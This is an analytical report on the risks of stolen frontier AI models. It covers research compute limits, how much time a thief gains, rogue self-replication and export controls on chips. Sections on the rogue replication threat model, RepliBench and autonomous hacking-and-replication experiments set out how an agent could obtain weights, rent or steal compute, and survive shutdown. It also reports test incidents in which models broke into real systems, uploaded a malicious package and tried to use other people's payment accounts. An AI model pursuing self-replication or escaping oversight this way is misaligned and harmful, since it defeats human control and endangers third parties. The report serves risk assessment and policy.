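The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which corresponds to r = 0.61 and no ceiling on output. The second estimate replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the models have grown. With this measure, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and a thief with a tenth of the lab's compute would be stuck at a tenth of the lab's present output.

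The data are too poor to show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, also for OpenAI in 2024, implies that experiments took nine times as much compute as the final training runs. The two ratios may measure different things, but the second is 27 times the first.

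Later work has not resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose coauthors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), describes the evidence on compute as mixed. They write that acceleration through software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and better methods might let them extrapolate more.

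Experiments could settle more than further argument could, as the title of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggests. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a lab give its teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would use AI agents instead of human researchers. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much they would gain from twice the staff or twice the compute.

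Past discoveries give some support to the view that scale matters. Epoch AI's guest article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer is also one of the ideas that help more in larger models. According to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, switching to it from an older design, the LSTM, cut training compute by a factor of 6.3 in a very small model and by a factor of 26 in one that used 30 times as much compute.

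Ho thinks the effects of scale will probably prevent an explosion in AI progress, but he is less sure about improvements from better training data. He gives about a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in a year. Davidson disagrees with Ho more in his arguments than in his forecast, which is a 10–40% chance of much the same outcome.

The compute that past research required is also a weaker guide to a thief's needs than to the lab's. The lab has already run the large experiments that went into the stolen model, and the thief gets much of their benefit with the weights. The thief would need experiments on that scale only to discover further advances.

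### What the labs have seen so far

AI now does much of the work at the leading labs, but it is less clear that their progress has sped up. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. AI also completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

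Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and greater investment by the organization. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more confident, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

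Both statements could be true, since AI's help might be large and still only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on an index that DeepMind tracked over time, while the later remark came from an interview. If a lab with vast numbers of chips has seen little acceleration, a thief running a similar model on far fewer chips should not expect much.

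Cunningham and colleagues reach a compatible result by calculating when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or compute. A thief who cannot get more chips is close to that position. They estimate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Below 15%, a thief with a fixed stock of chips would see progress slow over time.

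Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and note that the effect has been getting stronger. A model stolen a year or two from now might exceed the threshold. Chan and colleagues estimate that with full automation and no bottlenecks, the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about 18 months.

### Know-how that does not come with the weights

A thief who wants to improve on the stolen model may also lack the developer's knowledge of how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights account for much of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance.

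A model's weights reveal some of the methods behind it, but they don't record which data the developer chose, which experiments failed or how the staff kept a large training run stable. This missing knowledge may be a second barrier, after compute, though the thief's agents could rediscover part of it by using compute to repeat experiments that the lab has already run.

Know-how is harder to guard than model weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some of it is short enough to pass on in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain it. The experts they consulted rated recruiting insiders and exploiting careless staff as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

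An intelligence agency that can steal well-protected weights can therefore probably steal many of the insights as well. RAND's study warns that stealing the insights alone could save an adversary years of AI research. It proposes five security levels for insights, in addition to those for weights. The highest two would restrict researchers' travel and communication and divide researchers into groups that each know only part of the work. These measures would slow the lab's own research, so a company might reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its insights. A criminal group is less likely to try to steal both, so missing know-how would hold it back more than it would an intelligence agency.

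### Falling behind but arriving sooner

A thief with few chips can gain years from the theft even if it falls behind the leading lab again. Suppose a state is 12 months of the lab's progress behind and, for lack of chips, advances at a third of the lab's speed. It steals the lab's best model, and some dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on a massive scale, is six months of the lab's progress beyond that model.

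1. The lab reaches the capability after 6 months.
2. With the stolen model, the state has the same distance to cover at a third of the speed, so it arrives after 18 months.
3. By then the lab is 12 months of progress ahead, exactly as it was before the theft.
4. Without the theft, the state would have had 18 months of the lab's progress to cover, which would have taken it 54 months.

The theft gave the state the dangerous capability three years sooner, though it did not keep the state level with the lab. The time saved equals the original gap divided by the thief's speed relative to the lab's (12 months ÷ 1/3 = 36 months). A slower thief therefore saves more time by stealing, because it would have taken longer to make the same progress alone.

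Missing know-how would reduce the benefit. If the state could turn the stolen model into only half of the lab's lead, it would save 18 months. Open-weight models could reduce the benefit much further. If somebody published an equally good research model four months after the theft, in line with the recent lag of open-weight models, the state would have gained only four months. But that lag is measured only between released models. A thief inside a lab's network might find an unreleased model that open-weight developers will take much longer to match.

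The type of harm determines whether it matters more how far the thief trails the lab or when the thief reaches a given capability. In a military contest between states, a lead can be decisive. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into an overwhelming one, which a thief that remains far behind cannot do. Timing matters more for attacks on hospitals, banks or power grids, because the attacker only has to be ahead of the victims. The lab's newer models could help protect them, but only if the defenders get access and repair their systems in time.

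A theft can also do harm by making the lab itself less careful, even if the thief never catches up. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's research model in February 2027. China has fewer chips and never catches up, but it stays close enough that the Americans are reluctant to slow down when their next model appears unsafe. The story is not evidence that events would go this way. Its date for the theft is still two months away, and no comparable theft has become public.

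Keeping chips from a thief would still delay the danger in all these cases. If the state in the example could advance at only a sixth of the lab's speed, it would need 36 months instead of 18 after the theft, and defenders would have 30 months instead of 12 to prepare after the lab's own breakthrough.

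## Can a stolen autonomous agent find its own compute?

An autonomous agent needs far less compute than AI research does. It can start working on two rented servers, and its work may bring in money or access to other people's machines. In that case, the thief's own chips would limit only the operation's initial size. The more capable the agent, the less a shortage of compute would hold it back.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal AI systems that have escaped control, describes a feedback loop in which an agent with more resources becomes more capable. To keep the loop going, an agent would have to complete several difficult steps in a row, but researchers have mostly tested those steps separately.

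### The rogue replication threat model

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It concerns agents that obtain resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown with nobody in control of them. The process has four steps:

1. **Obtaining the weights.** A model normally runs on its developer's servers and has no access to its own weights, so it would first have to get hold of them.
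2. **Acquiring compute.** The agent earns or steals money to rent chips, or breaks into machines that have them.
3. **Surviving shutdown.** It installs copies on several machines, so that the others keep running when somebody finds one.
4. **Growing.** The copies repeat the process and adapt to whatever people do to stop them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that copies which hide better or earn more would gradually replace the rest.

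A theft completes the first step for the agent. The thief can help with the second by supplying start-up money and a person or company in whose name to rent servers. The third step becomes easier because no responsible owner is trying to turn the agent off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that even if a company had deployed the agent itself, nobody would have the authority to shut down every copy once they had spread across other organizations' systems.

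Theft also makes it less important whether a model would ever try to spread on its own. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports no known confirmed case outside controlled research in which an AI system tried to copy itself or resist shutdown. That is reassuring about accidents, but a thief can tell the agent to spread.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published the first detailed measurements in 2025. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on that compute and keeping it there. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as passing a customer identity check or buying compute from a cloud provider. In 15 of the 20 groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

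The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracked success rates on 11 of the 20 tests over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and compute and weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines.

These scores are weak evidence about the whole process, because a real agent would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

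The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February 2026 that models still could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud compute. These checks would stop an escaped model more often than a stolen one, because a human thief can deal with the provider directly.

### Copying by hacking

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to test the steps together. The researchers gave each agent one instruction, with no further human help, to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there, including the software that lets it act as an agent. The target was a website with a single, easily exploited security flaw, and the researchers had made sure that its machine had suitable chips. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

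| Agent | Model it copied | Attempts | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
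| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The table excludes attempts in which the agent refused, which were more than half of all attempts for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B. Excluding them makes the figures more relevant to theft, since a thief could remove the refusals. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 attempts but set up only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control about as often and set up 29 working copies. So nearly all of the improvement was in installing the copy, one of the stages where the UK AI Security Institute had found models weakest.

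Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread from there to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different security flaw. Making the three copies took a total of 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. This demonstration doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, a copy produced another working copy in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third.

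These results make some published assessments out of date. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published a month later, relies on the 2025 tests and still describes copying onto outside machines as out of reach.

But Air and colleagues made the task much easier than it would be in practice. They told the agents which machine to attack. The targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and the websites stored login details for the machines they ran on, which is rare. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable over the internet and are insecure enough to break into.

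A simple calculation shows how much this matters. A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one other before somebody shuts it down:

new copies per copy = attempts before shutdown × chance of success per attempt

One round of copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments. If a copy made one attempt an hour, it would have to survive for about 17 hours to replace itself at a 6% success rate, or little more than an hour at 81%. Companies take far longer to notice an intrusion, with a median of 10 days according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

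But this assumes that every attempt finds a suitable target. If only one attempt in a thousand found one, even an agent with an 81% success rate would need 51 days. The agent could shorten that by making many attempts at once, but this would make it easier to notice.

### Break-ins at real companies

Several incidents in 2026 weakened the objection that agents can only break into easy practice targets. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had entered real companies' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. A first search of 141,006 test runs found three of the incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious as the four.

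In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

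Nobody had stolen the models in the four incidents that Anthropic examined, and none of the models tried to spread. Each worked alone on its assigned exercise and did not hide what it was doing. The incidents matter here as evidence of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had said in February that agents reliably fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress, but each of these runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic normally uses to block cyberattacks, as a stolen copy would.

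In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as failures to contain a test. He argues that ordinary security measures still determine whether an attack succeeds. Better containment of tests would not help after a theft, because a thief has no wish to contain the agent. His point about security measures still holds for well-defended organizations, but an agent looking for compute can choose the weakest ones.

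Agents' hacking skills are also improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 it put the doubling time at a few months and said recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

### What states and criminals would use them for

A state that steals an autonomous agent probably has its own data centers, so it does not need the agent to find compute. It might still want an agent that can find its own, because investigators could trace servers rented by the state's officials back to it. Such agents could spy on many networks at once, keep hidden access to them for months, and disrupt them in a crisis. A shortage of skilled staff limits how many such operations an intelligence agency can run today, and copies of a capable agent would ease that shortage.

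States have already used AI in this way without stealing a model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Anthropic banned the accounts within about ten days, but banning accounts would not stop a stolen copy.

A state might hesitate to release an agent that supports itself, for fear of losing control of it. Russia's NotPetya malware spread far beyond its intended victims in 2017 and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Unlike NotPetya, a capable agent could change its methods when defenders responded.

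Criminal groups would want agents mainly for fraud, extortion and theft. They have a greater need than a major state for an agent that earns the money for its own compute, since few could afford thousands of chips in advance.

North Korea combines the motives of a state and a criminal group. According to the analytics company Elliptic, its hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. At $4.54 per chip per hour, that would be enough to rent about 50,000 H200s for a year. A thief like this may have less trouble paying for the chips than finding someone willing to rent them out.

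### Paying the rent

An agent that rents its compute must earn at least enough to cover the rent. Two servers running 15 to 150 agents cost about $1,700 a day, so each agent must earn $12 to $116 a day. Skilled workers in most rich countries earn more than that, so the target looks easy to meet.

But customers would not have to pay a stolen agent a human's wage. They could buy the same work from the model's developer or run an open-weight model that is nearly as good, and this competition would push the price down toward the cost of compute. The developer probably has cheaper compute than the thief, so honest work might leave little or no profit. Crime avoids this competition, but a bank or exchange might freeze the proceeds.

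There is little evidence on whether agents can earn enough money to support themselves. RepliBench found models relatively good at obtaining money, but only in simplified tasks. During its break-in, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use other people's payment accounts and to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. It failed to get the money, but it then found a free email service that worked just as well.

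Even a small profit could matter if the agents reinvested it. Suppose a group of agents starts with sixteen chips, earns 10% more than its rent each week and spends the surplus on renting more chips. After a year it would have about 2,270 chips (16 × 1.1⁵²). This assumes that the group can always find enough profitable work and someone willing to rent it more chips.

It also assumes that nobody interferes. If cloud companies closed a tenth of the agents' accounts each week, the weekly growth factor would fall from 1.1 to 0.99 (1.1 × 0.9), and the operation would slowly shrink. With a 20% profit, however, it would still grow by 8% a week and reach almost 900 chips after a year. Imperfect enforcement could therefore stop an agent that barely covers its costs but only slow a very profitable one. Any such enforcement depends on whether cloud companies could recognize the accounts.

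An agent that steals compute doesn't have to pay for it. OpenAI's models used a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal during their attack in July 2026, so agents can already do this for a single job. To keep running, an agent would have to replace each account or machine once its owner noticed the bill or the missing capacity.

### Large models are harder to spread

The objection that the copied models were small has held up better than the one about easy targets. Air and colleagues' agents made copies that ran on only one or two chips, and the largest model had about 119 GB of weights. The 2,000 GB model in the two-server example would need sixteen H200s with fast connections between them. Far fewer machines on the internet could run it, and copying it would take longer and be easier to notice.

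Smaller models are weakening the compute barrier. In tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded as often as GPT-5.4, and a 27-billion-parameter model can fit on a high-end gaming chip if its weights are stored at lower precision. A thief could also distill the stolen model into a smaller one, though the smaller model would be somewhat less capable.

Anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B, so nobody needs to steal a model to build a self-spreading agent of that quality. Stealing a leading model adds to the danger only to the extent that it is better than the freely available ones, and the best models are likely to be among the hardest to run on hacked machines, and therefore to spread.

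A thief can get around part of this difficulty by keeping the large model in one place. An agent works over the network, so its weights do not have to be on the machines it attacks. A few rented or privately owned servers could direct operations in many countries. Such an operation would be easier to stop than a spreading population of copies, because shutting down those few servers would end it. But someone would have to find them, and the host country's government would have to be willing to act.

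## Can chip export controls keep enough compute away?

US export controls limit which AI chips companies may sell to China and some other countries. China has far less compute than the United States, partly because of these controls, which limits how many simulated researchers and experiments a Chinese program could run with a stolen model. But China already has about 100,000 times as many chips as the two-server example needs to run one copy, so the controls can slow a state that wants to overtake a leading lab but cannot stop it from using a stolen model.

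### How a chip comes under the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export license. It classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. An H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

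TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia then made versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange condition and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips.

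TPP doesn't count memory, so it is a better guide to how well a chip trains models than to how well it runs them. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules, and the chip's TPP is only about 2,400. Yet it can read 4,000 GB per second from memory, compared with 4,800 for the H200. Twenty-four H20s with 96 GB each could hold the 2,000 GB model from the earlier example. The US government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025.

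A January 2026 rule set limits on both TPP and memory speed. Exporters can now apply to sell chips below both limits to China, and officials decide case by case. Applications for faster chips face a presumption of denial, which means that officials normally refuse them.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Applications to export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
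| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| *Limits in the rule* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### From near-prohibition to licensed sales

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025, under the Trump administration, that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally repealed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

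During those 18 months, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. One, from November 2023, required a license to ship advanced chips to firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those firms operate. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so some exporters wondered whether BIS had suspended it too. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it had not. Shipping advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, requires a license, just as shipping them to the parent company would. But BIS did not tell data centers operating within the rules to stop using chips they already had.

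The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is the rule that opened the way for H200 sales. Its main conditions are:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
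- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.

None of these conditions concerns which model the chips run. A buyer that met all of them could still run a stolen one.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, worked out how many chips the cap allows. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and that 85% of those sold went to American customers:

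2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips

AMD's MI325X raises the total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. The cap will probably not rise much, because American buyers have switched to newer chips. If officials also approved the other chips that now qualify for case-by-case review, including the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million.

CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Once chips are in China, one company can pass them to another or give it remote access, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. The US government can also change the cap at any time.

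Actual sales may be much lower than the rule's cap. CNAS reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that the government had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary".

### China's share of the world's compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains are a chip's top speed for 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. An H200 has the same top speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, although it has much more memory and can hold more of a stolen model. The unit is a better guide to how much training a country could do than to how many agents it could run.

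According to Epoch AI's newest estimates, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 14 million of the total, or 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about one million, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. This count leaves out some chips, probably including smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about two million.

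Even two million could be far off. CNAS cites an earlier Epoch AI report on AI supercomputers that gave the United States 74% of the world's compute in early 2025 and all other countries except China 11.5%, which leaves about 14% for China. The gap between 14% and 5% shows how uncertain outsiders are about the size of China's stock. It doesn't measure how much China's share fell, because the two sets of data cover different things.

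Estimates of China's own chip production also vary. For 2026, the research company SemiAnalysis forecast 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Bloomberg forecast 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS converted both forecasts to H200-equivalents and averaged them to get 390,000, less than half of what the export cap would allow China to buy.

The main constraint on Chinese production is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip. The United States controls exports of this memory separately. If Chinese manufacturers overcame the shortage, they could make many more chips than CNAS expects. Since memory often determines how many agents a chip can serve, restricting it may hinder the use of a stolen model more than restricting processing speed does.

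### Diverted chips

Large numbers of chips get past the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the central estimate is right, smuggling has increased China's compute by about half.

Trade statistics give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, but rarely by a factor of six. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

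The largest criminal case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Fortune (2026) reports that the servers contained H200 and B200 chips and that prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

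The contractor pleaded guilty on October 8 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters). His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two. The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

If the allegation about those few weeks is true, the shipments were large compared with what a thief would need to run a stolen model. At an assumed $500,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 8,000 chips, enough to run about 500 copies of the model in the two-server example, or between 7,600 and 76,000 agents.

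Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company was suspected of steering chips to China, according to *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline of the affair. The suspicions remain unproven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

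Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. He said that Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

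Huang had long maintained that Nvidia's most advanced chips were not reaching China, but he conceded to the senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said the company had never knowingly diverted chips and could not track them through every resale.

The Megaspeed case also raised doubts about enforcement. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's general counsel called a senior Commerce Department official about the case in late summer 2025. Bloomberg reported that BIS staff then faced restrictions on their investigation, and that the Justice Department eventually asked BIS to pause it. If the report is accurate, BIS, the agency responsible for the controls, was not free to pursue one of its most important cases.

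Smuggling finished chips is only one way around the controls. According to CNAS, researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had probably obtained nearly three million chips for its 910B processor from TSMC through another company. Some of the compute counted as domestic in China therefore came from a foreign factory.

### Stock and flow

Export controls act on the flow of new chips into a country. A thief can use the stock, which consists of all the chips already there:

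stock at year's end = stock at the start + domestic production + legal imports + smuggled imports − retired chips

Suppose that China had two million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, produced another 390,000 during the year and retired none. Without any legal or smuggled imports, it would have about 2.4 million at the end of the year. If it bought everything that the cap allows, it would have about 3.3 million. A perfect year-long embargo would therefore leave China with 27% less compute than if it bought up to the cap.

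A longer embargo would have more effect, because old chips fail or become too expensive to run. But that takes years, and a stolen model can run on existing chips immediately.

The next table compares China's estimated stock with the three scales of use worked out earlier.

| Agents running at once | H200 chips | Share of China's compute (about 2 million) | Share of the smuggled chips (about 660,000) |
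|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 150 | 16 | 0.0008% | 0.002% |
| 400 to 3,700 | 400 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 40,000 to 370,000 | 40,000 | 2% | 6% |

These shares are somewhat too low, because many chips in China have less memory than an H200. The example model would need 32 H100s instead of 16 H200s. Engineers would also have to adapt the stolen model's software to run it on Huawei chips. But even if every share were ten times as large, a Chinese state program could still run hundreds of thousands of agents on a fifth of the country's compute.

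It would not need foreign chips. At the rate CNAS expects for 2026, Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 40,000 H200s in just over five weeks.

Experiments need far more compute than this, so the shortage could hold a thief back. The usual comparison between the United States and China exaggerates this disadvantage, because American compute is spread across many companies and uses. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an average of at most 1.3 million each. China's total stock was larger than that average.

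China's chips are also spread across many companies that use them for other work. But a government that considered AI research a top priority could take over some of the chips. A quarter of the stock, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, would be more than a third of what the three American labs have on average. The labs also use much of their compute to serve customers, while the state could use all of its share for research. By the end of 2025, China may therefore have had enough chips to advance at a third of a lab's speed, like the state in the earlier example.

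The leading labs have grown quickly since then. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone now has about three quarters as much computing power as all of China had, by these estimates, a year ago. If a Chinese program could not expand as fast, the amount of research it could do would shrink relative to a leading lab's.

A state with few chips, such as North Korea, probably could not assemble 40,000 without attracting attention, so the controls may well prevent it from running a large research program at home. But a team of autonomous agents can run on two servers, which hold sixteen chips, and controls that let hundreds of thousands of chips through will not reliably stop so few. The controls do not hinder a criminal group in Europe or the United States, which can legally buy servers there.

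### Controls on the model itself

For a short time, the United States also planned to control the export of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting them to most countries would have required a license. Companies never had to comply because BIS abandoned enforcement just before the requirement took effect. The repeal of November 2026 removed the classification.

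Losing the license requirement matters little once a theft has happened, because it applied to companies that wanted to move their own weights abroad, and a thief would have ignored it. It might have helped prevent a theft by limiting how many countries companies stored copies in, and therefore how many places the weights could be stolen from.

The Commerce Department tried a different approach on June 12, 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all customers.

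The directive treated access to a model as an export. Its legal basis was far from obvious, because the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. It still worked because Anthropic could switch off every copy that customers were using, but nobody could have switched off a stolen copy on a server in another country.

Khawam argues that developers lose control of open-weight models once the weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, except that the thief may keep the copy secret, which makes it harder to find but also keeps it out of other people's hands. Of the controls described here, the classification for weights and the directive on access act on the developer, so they stop working once a copy has escaped. Hardware controls still work after that, because whoever holds the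 copy needs chips to run it.

Hardware controls can restrict finished chips, high-bandwidth memory or the machines that make both. The further back in the supply chain a control applies, the longer it takes to take effect. Denying China a lithography machine today reduces the number of chips it can make in later years. This wouldn't limit what a thief could do right after a theft this month, but it could limit how much research the thief can do in those later years.

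### Slower research or faster substitution?

The best argument for the controls is that they limit scale. CNAS points out that Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as the critical bottleneck to their progress. American compute has been roughly tripling each year, and if that continued while exports to China stayed fixed, the gap would widen. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about seven times China's estimated stock of compute. Tripling their holdings during 2026 would have given them 18 times as much as China if it had imported nothing, or 13 times as much if it had bought everything the cap allowed.

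A wider gap gives defenders more time. In the earlier example, the state needed 18 months after the theft to reach the dangerous capability. With 27% fewer chips, and so 27% less research, it would need about 25 months if progress fell in proportion. If parallel researchers duplicated much of each other's work (λ = 0.5), it would need about 21 months. A year of perfect controls on H200-class chips might delay the state by three to seven months. That could be long enough for defenders to repair many of the software flaws the state hoped to exploit, but the delay would not prevent the attack.

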